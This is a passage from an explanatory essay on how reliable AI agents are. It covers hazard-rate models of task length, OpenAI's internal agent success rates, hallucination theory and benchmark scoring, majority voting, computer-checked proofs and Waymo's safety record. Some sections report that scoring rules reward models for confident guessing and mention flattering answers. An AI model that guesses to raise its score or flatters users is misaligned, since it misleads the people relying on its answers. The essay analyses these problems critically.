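Here $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had even odds at 59 minutes and odds of four to one at 15 minutes, about a quarter of the length, so its $b$ was close to 1. If $b$ is exactly 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, because 99% success means odds of 99 to 1.

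The table applies the three formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | Logistic, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 4 h |
| 90% horizon | 2 h 26 min | 42 min | 1 h 47 min |
| 99% horizon | 14 min | 50 seconds | 10 min |
| Chance of finishing a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take two days' work might thus be dependable for ten minutes or for less than one. The choice of $k$ matters as much as the choice of curve. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ for leading models range from 0.6 to 0.9, and at 0.9 the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of almost 9 minutes.

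### Ord withdraws his model

Hamilton found that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model he tested. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate after all. He did not treat the Weibull curve's better fit as decisive, because that curve includes his own as a special case and so must fit at least as well.

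The correction implies that agents do better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. His original rule therefore probably overestimates how long an agent can work at 99% reliability.

The evidence also somewhat weakens the simple compounding-error argument. If every part of a task were equally risky and every mistake fatal, success on very long tasks would fall much faster than it does. For the 64-hour task in the table, this constant-hazard assumption gives a 6% success rate, while the two curves that allow the hazard to fall both give 20%.

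### Do people recover from errors better?

When Hamilton fitted the same Weibull curve to METR's human testers, he got a shape of about 0.37, well below that of any leading model. Ord had already noticed in 2025 that people's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. It was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave about 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, the figure for four half-lives, so the gap is larger than he said.) A shape of 0.37 gives 22%, close to the observed figure, and a shape of 0.6 gives 9%.

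Hamilton suggests that people are better than models at correcting errors. He argues that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas a model has a higher risk of random failure throughout. He compares this with the puzzle of why a blue whale, which has about a thousand times as many cells as a person, doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often. The reason is probably that large, long-lived animals evolved better ways of suppressing errors. In his fits, more capable models have a lower risk of failure overall, but the way that risk changes over the course of a task doesn't improve with model size. If that is right, scale makes agents fail less often but doesn't make their risk of failure fall during a task as it does for people.

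A mix of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling hazard, which weakens this evidence for a gap that scale doesn't close. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of four hours, with a constant hazard in each group. The agent will succeed on 48% of two-hour tasks and 13% of eight-hour tasks. A constant hazard fitted to the two-hour result would predict 5% at eight hours, so the hazard appears to fall in the pooled results even though the agent never corrects an error. Ord raised this possibility himself in 2025. GPT-5's results suggest it is real, since the model always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length.

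The same applies to people. METR pooled the results of testers with different abilities, and the weaker testers' success falls off at shorter task lengths. A group like this would have a lower shape parameter than any of its members.

METR's data can't separate these explanations because it shows whether an attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. The "hazard over time" comes from comparing separate tasks of different lengths, and Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in this data. Researchers could test error correction directly by planting a mistake partway through a task and counting how often people and agents fix it.

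### Why the data fit all the curves

Hamilton compared his Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve on 14 language models. Each fitted better for seven, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The curves are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success, where most of the informative data lie, but they diverge at the extremes. Ord estimates that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of that under the logistic. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

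More testing could in principle settle the matter, but Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. For similar reasons, METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If 1% of tasks have a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent will appear to be 99% reliable.

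The Weibull curve is also hard to trust on very short tasks. With a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, it gives people a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds, which is implausibly short for skilled programmers. The curve describes how people do over hours but fails badly when extended to seconds, so the 50 seconds it gives for an agent may also be too low.

On the other hand, all three curves could overestimate success on short tasks, because each has the failure rate shrinking to zero as tasks get shorter. Hamilton objects to the logistic curve because real systems keep a floor of random error, but his own curve has no floor either. If an agent misreads one request in 50 regardless of length, its success rate never reaches 99%, so it has no 99% horizon.

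### How long would dependable work take to arrive?

Reliability can keep improving even with a lower shape. If $h$ doubles while the shape stays the same, the 80%, 90% and 99% horizons also double. METR expects this too, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so similar. Hamilton suggests that developers will need to train models to reduce their hazard during a task, as people do, but in his formula a model with an unchanged shape still eventually reaches high reliability on long tasks.

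The choice of curve affects how long the 99% horizon takes to reach a length that the 50% horizon has already reached. Ord calculated in 2025 that this delay would be about four years if the horizons doubled every seven months. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years with constant hazard and a few months more with the logistic curve. With a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, it is about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years. The estimates therefore differ by about a year and a half at most. Someone who thinks general AI is decades away needs a stronger reason than this difference, such as evidence that the doubling will stop or that it doesn't carry over to ordinary work.

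### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures for the company's own researchers' work, which is much messier than METR's tasks. From March to October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that coding agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates vary widely around the averages, and here the kind of work predicts them much better than length alone does. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models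 train.

These figures also allow a rough check on the curves. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length should square the success rate, so 46% at two to four hours implies about 21% at four to eight hours, but the actual rate was 35%. A Weibull curve through the two October points has a shape parameter of about 0.44, and the March points give 0.47. Both are closer to METR's values for human testers than for models, but the cause is more likely a mixture of tasks than human-like error correction, because pooling results flattens the curve when agents do one kind of work three times as well as another.

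The same two curves give a 50% horizon of roughly 35 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are crude, especially for March, when both measured rates were far below 50%. They imply nearly two doublings in seven months, about the pace of METR's benchmark trend.

OpenAI warns that staff may change which tasks they give to agents as models improve, which could bias the success rate in either direction. Researchers who become more ambitious would lower the rate by handing over harder work, while those who learn what agents are good at would raise it.

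Researchers use agents heavily despite their low success rates. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and the median researcher used about $2,400 of computing a day at list prices. They still have to check the results, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

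### Naam's case against the graphs

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit forecasts built on METR's chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

Naam compares these figures with the horizons that benchmarks predict. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five extra points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so forecasters use the index to estimate horizons for newer models. The estimates are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that predicted very rapid progress, overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's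 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend predicted.

He uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Naam's figures are a serious problem for anyone who reads METR's chart as a schedule for replacing researchers, a reading METR itself warns against. Some of the gap comes from what the two measurements count. METR times newcomers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own staff would need, this difference in speed could account for up to a factor of 10 out of the 33, leaving a factor of about 3. However, nobody has measured the difference for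 OpenAI's tasks.

The benchmark figure of nearly nine hours is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure.

The gap is also wider at the 80% threshold. The 50% horizon is about four times the 80% horizon on METR's tasks, but about 13 times on the rough curve for OpenAI's October figures, because success there falls so gradually with task length that it reaches 80% only on very short tasks. OpenAI's 50% horizon could therefore keep up with METR's trend even while its 80% horizon fell behind, as Naam says it did.

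Naam makes a stronger case about what the numbers mean for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. METR's benchmark trend doesn't show that agents can do ordinary work dependably, and OpenAI's figures show that on many kinds of work they can't yet. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart against a critic who extrapolated METR's trend and others to predict very short AI timelines. But Hanania's argument depends on the gap lasting, and a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or less than two years at the benchmark's pace.

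The gap would last if some failures had nothing to do with task length. A study in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. If reviewers rejected half of an agent's work even on short tasks, the agent could never reach an 80% success rate by their standard, even if its 50% horizon by METR's standard were a thousand hours.

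## Why do language models still state falsehoods with confidence?

Some failures have little to do with the length of a task. In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents a false statement as fact.

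Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pre-training makes some hallucinations statistically unavoidable, and that later training doesn't remove them because the tests developers care about reward guessing. If they are right, some of the unreliability that critics attribute to a missing idea is caused by how the tests are scored.

### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

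Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with deciding whether a statement is valid, which is easier than writing one. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume has no errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

Any language model can be used to tell valid statements from plausible falsehoods, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If $E$ is the set of plausible falsehoods, a statement is accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejected otherwise.

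Each mistake under this rule shows up in what the model writes. If the rule accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood more than $1/|E|$ of its probability and will sometimes write it. If the rule rejects a truth, the model gives too little probability to something that does occur in real text. The missing probability has to go somewhere, and most of it ends up on falsehoods. Adding these up gives

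$\mathrm{err} \geq 2 \cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is how often the accept-or-reject rule is wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

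The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the share of real text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Pre-training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its prediction error just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. This is a kind of calibration, but it applies to the model's text as a whole, not to the confidence that an agent states.

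### Facts that appear only once

Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they can't work out a birthday they have never seen because birthdays follow no pattern. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the share of such unseen facts. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species logged exactly once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

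Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pre-training. The errors needn't be on those birthdays, which the model may have memorised. Their share gives an estimate of how many other birthdays are missing from the data.

The full bound subtracts a correction of $(35 + 6 \ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. In the birthday case, the floor is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. The formula does not include model size, so a larger network trained on the same text has the same floor. More text could lower it, but only if the new text repeats known facts more often than it introduces obscure ones.

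The theorem assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others, that there is one way to write it, and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues say that dropping the unrealistic assumptions should mostly mean more errors. Dropping independence seems to me likely to mean fewer, since many real facts can be partly guessed from others, as when a surname hints at a nationality. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier form of the argument, also needed an extra assumption. According to *Innovation* (2026), without it the bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

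### Why hallucination is avoidable

The theorem applies to models that imitate text well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would imitate human text poorly, so its $\delta$ would be large. Training after pre-training can also teach a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong.

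Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, a result summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). They define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's answer and the true one, so "I don't know" would presumably count as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid, so the two results don't conflict.

### How tests reward guessing

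Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose adding a line to each question saying that the model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

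$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. "I don't know" scores zero, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds $t$ and decline otherwise.

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Lose 1 point ($t=0.5$) | Lose 3 points ($t=0.75$) | Lose 9 points ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
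| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The preprint gives the penalty for $t=0.75$ as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets a model adjust to it. If the penalty is not stated, a cautious model will score higher than a bold one under some penalties and lower under others.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows that accuracy scores can hide large differences in error rates. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0, higher than both.

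### Objections

The proposed rule is useful only if a model has some signal of when it is likely to be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology* (2025), a direct rebuttal, objects that the incentive account presupposes such a signal. The SimpleQA figures are some evidence that it exists. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined half the questions, yet its accuracy was only two points below o4-mini's, whereas declining half at random would have lowered a similar model's accuracy by about twelve points. On harder work the signal can be poor, as it was for the most accurate agent on GAIA in the Princeton study.

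Models sometimes state falsehoods that they have learned rather than guessed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models repeat common human misconceptions, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) covers work that traces hallucinations to false associations that outweigh the true ones. Penalizing wrong answers does not stop a model from stating a falsehood it is 95% confident in. Kalai and colleagues accept that models copy errors from their training data, but their theorem assumes that the data contain none.

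Another gap is the lack of experiments. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking* (2026), the analysis names both inability and incentive as causes of hallucination but does not separate them by experiment. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own training regardless of public leaderboards, so the claim that leaderboards make hallucination persist is partly a claim about competition between companies.

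In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* also reports his point that estimating confidence could take significantly more computing. The 30% is shaky, because the 20% in the paper is a hypothetical about birthdays and most people ask chatbots about better-documented things. His point about incentives is stronger, since a company that sells chatbot subscriptions may gain more from a pleasing answer than from an honest refusal. That incentive is weaker when the customers are businesses that would pay for fewer errors.

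### How often models of 2026 get facts wrong

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test, AA-Omniscience, that measures separately how much a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. The test reports accuracy, a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A model with a hallucination rate of 86% may therefore still answer most questions correctly.

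The published scores are enough to estimate how each model's answers divide. The GPT-5.5 figures come from an earlier Artificial Analysis table, and the others from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder set of questions introduced in October 2026.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
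| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new test, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. If each wrong answer lost three points, Carbon would lead Fable 5.1 by about 45 to 2. Neither model was necessarily optimizing for that penalty, and Fable 5.1 might decline to answer more often if told about it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it can have answered at most about half the questions correctly.

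Accuracy has clearly improved, with the best score on the older questions rising from 57% in the spring to 67% in a later copy of the table. Willingness to decline to answer has improved much more at some companies than at others. In November 2025 the lowest hallucination rate among leading models was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and GPT-5's was more than three times as high. GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5. In June 2026 the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rate of 94%, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog. GPT-6 Astra's net score of 44 and the accuracy of the models ahead of it imply a rate below about two thirds, so OpenAI has made some progress since GPT-5.5.

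Increasing a model's size seems to improve its accuracy more than its ability to decline questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4 led on accuracy in 2025 because of its size, which Elon Musk put at 3 trillion parameters. But the lowest hallucination rate in the later table, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. That fits OpenAI's remark that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits, though a model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question.

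Developers' own figures don't always show better factual accuracy from one release to the next. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, gives higher factual error rates for the 29 October version than for the 7 October version on all six of its measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Both versions made fewer errors than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. The update was meant to make answers shorter and less flattering. OpenAI published the error rates only as a chart.

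New language models have almost stopped inventing academic references, a well-known failure of early models. According to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, researchers repeated the prompts behind 50 reported quirks of language models on 20 models and found that nearly half the quirks had mostly disappeared. The analysis has not been peer reviewed. Fake references in published papers have still increased since 2023, probably in part because people use older models.

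The British fact-checkers Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right, but that the chatbots gave wrong ones in the same confident tone. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The birthday theory doesn't explain that mistake, because Starmer's job was among the best-documented facts in British politics. The training text was correct when people wrote it, but the chatbot needed to check whether it was still true.

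### What better grading would leave unsolved

This is an awkward case for the argument that general AI needs new ideas, because scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer takes no new kind of model and no more computing power for pre-training. Gemini 4 Carbon's 5% rate of wrong answers, compared with GPT-5.5's 37%, suggests that developers can remove a large share of confident errors on factual questions with existing methods, although Google may have changed much else. Some test designers already penalize such errors. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination.

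But a model that declines 37% of the questions still can't answer them. A refusal is better for an employer than a confident falsehood, though the employer still has to get the answer elsewhere.

Kalai and colleagues' theory also allows for errors caused by a missing concept. Besides patternless facts, they list "poor models", which can't represent what they need to learn. Their example is a model from the 1980s that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it can't see the first word, so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong half the time. Changing how its answers are marked would not fix this. A modern case is counting letters. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.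 The improvement came from a different way of working, which is closer to what Sutskever is asking for than a new penalty would be.

The coding model in Sutskever's example has a similar problem. It kept swapping one bug for another, presumably with confidence each time, and a rule about when to answer helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. The theory also treats a response as a single decision to answer or decline. An agent several hours into a job makes hundreds of smaller decisions, and if it stops at each doubtful one, a person has to be there to take over.

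## Can a reliable system be built from an unreliable model?

People don't have to take over at each doubtful decision if something else can catch the mistakes. Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts. Bits in a computer's memory occasionally flip by accident, but the hardware can store extra bits that let it detect and correct most of these errors, so programmers can ignore them. If something similar works for language models, general AI might not need the model itself to be reliable.

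### Taking a vote

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If a model is right 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$

Three votes therefore cut the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five cut it to 0.9%.

Taking a majority vote of three attempts helps only if the attempts fail on different occasions. An agent that always fails on the same one task in ten will get it wrong all three times, and its accuracy will stay at 90%. Most cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time the three votes are independent, and half the time they are all right or all wrong together. The majority is then right 93.6% of the time, which is half the gain that fully independent votes would give.

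A standard formula, given in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), converts $N$ votes with correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$

With a correlation of 0.5 between votes, three votes are worth 1.5 independent votes, and a thousand are worth just under 2. When all the votes come from one model, the correlation arises because some questions are harder for it than others. Voting can correct the model's occasional slips but not its misconceptions, so as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

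*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that voting among a model's answers to the same question raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points, and that the gain shrinks as the model improves. Voting among different models should help more if they make different mistakes. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to agree on wrong answers, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

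In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group has the knowledge but voting can't recover it. That conclusion is too generous, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

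### A million steps without a mistake

Voting did far better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025), which applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that had already featured in a dispute over whether reasoning models really reason. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would typically make its first mistake within about a thousand moves.

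The researchers, at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns in between, to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. No call had to read the puzzle's growing history, which could have confused the model.

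For each move, the system collected at least three answers and accepted the first one to get three votes ahead of any rival. If $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right, $k$ is the required lead and $s$ is the number of steps, the chance of a perfect run is at least

$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$

This assumes that every wrong answer is the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting, but also that errors are independent, which favours it. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these results:

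| Chance of error in one answer | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | 98% |
| 1% | about 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A longer task needs only a slightly bigger lead. At an error rate of 0.1%, a task of a billion steps would need a lead of four for the same 99.9% chance of success.

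The system solved the puzzle without a mistake, using at least 3.1 million calls to the model, nearly all in the first three rounds of voting. The team estimated that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. An expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it had never made an error. Splitting the work into such small steps also kept the cost down, because votes count only if they match exactly. If each call had made 10,000 moves, almost no two answers would have matched, and by the paper's formula the run would have cost more than 10,000 times as much.

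Correlated errors still appeared. One move needed 18 votes, and in the published wrong answers for it, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The system reduced such errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model had become confused. It also discarded any answer with a missing or duplicated disk.

This puzzle is about as favourable a case as one could design. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. They knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure error rates beforehand and choose the cheapest combination of model and lead that would work. A short description of the disks captures everything that matters about earlier moves, and two answers can be compared simply by checking whether they are identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program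 would also solve the puzzle, though they were testing endurance. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan".

Most office work includes making the plan as well as carrying it out, and no number of votes on the individual steps would fix a bad plan. Two good drafts of a contract will also differ in wording, so a program can't count them as votes for the same answer unless another model judges whether they match, and that model can be wrong too.

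### When a computer can check the answer

Voting fails if a model is usually wrong, but a reliable check makes even a poor model useful. Computer-verified mathematics is the clearest example. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. If a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding one in 500 independent attempts, and the checker will reject the failures.

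The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to check that this statement matches what the mathematician meant. If someone writes a theorem about all prime numbers divisible by four, for example, a model can prove that they have any property, because there are no such numbers.

Software tests are a weaker check, since they cover only some inputs and are a poor measure of how easy the code is to maintain. The review by project maintainers that METR reported shows how much tests can miss. When a check accepts some wrong answers, the quality of the model matters again. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, 99.4% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right 10% of the time, only 69% of them are, and retrying until an answer passes doesn't raise that share.

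Many tasks have no quick or easy check. A company may need years to find out whether it hired the right person, and it never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done. Checking a legal opinion can take a second lawyer nearly as long as writing it. Some mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, cause harm before any check can help.

### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

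Self-driving cars are a long-running attempt to make an impressive but unreliable system dependable. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described it to Patel in October 2025 as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% has two, and each further nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. In Karpathy's experience, every nine takes about the same amount of work, and he thinks Tesla gained two or three in his five years there.

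He offered this as a rule of thumb, without measurements, and Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium attributes the same rule to "workplace folklore". Still, the rule roughly agrees with the failure curves for AI agents. If the hazard is constant, the failure rate on a short task halves whenever the time horizon doubles, so with one doubling every four months, each additional nine of reliability takes about 13 months. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, it takes about 22 months. Going from 90% to 99.999% would then take between four and a half and seven and a half years, if the doubling trend lasted that long.

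Self-driving cars took longer. Karpathy points to a self-driving truck that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1986. He also recalls a flawless ride around Palo Alto that a friend at Waymo, Google's sister company, gave him in about 2014, which made him think the technology was very close. Nine years later, Waymo's cars had driven only 7.14 million miles without a human driver, according to Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

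The total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
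| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

People are very reliable drivers by the standards of AI agents. The human benchmark is about one injury crash per 265,000 miles, so self-driving cars needed more than five nines of reliability per mile just to match it. Waymo has about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, which is less than one nine better than the human benchmark. On serious injuries, it is ahead by a little more than one nine.

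Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and a method its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The serious-injury figure comes from about three crashes, against roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo needs police reports to classify those crashes and can't always get them, so the count may be too low. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%. Crash figures also leave out failures that end without a collision, such as a car that stops and blocks an ambulance.

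Even with those reservations, the record is strong evidence that engineers can make an imperfect learned system dependable by surrounding it with a great deal of support. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and laser sensors, which fail for different reasons. Darkness hampers a camera but not a radar, for example, so their errors are less correlated than those in three votes from one language model. The cars also use detailed maps that Waymo prepares in advance, and they operate only in areas the company has chosen.

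When a driverless car meets something unusual, it can ask a person for more information. Waymo says this remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and that an outside audit found the programme follows the industry's best practices. Karpathy suspects that people are more involved than passengers realise, and that companies have moved the driver out of sight without fully removing the job, but he told Patel that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Asking for help works partly because a car can usually slow down or stop while it waits.

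Patel objected that carmakers spent much of that time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Putting a model to work in a new field might therefore be more like taking an existing self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because language models still have many gaps and software engineering alone covers a much wider range of tasks than driving. Patel put the human record at about one driving mistake every seven years, but a coding agent could write seven years' worth of a person's code in far less time, so the same error rate per line would mean much more frequent mistakes.

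### How much practice does driving take?

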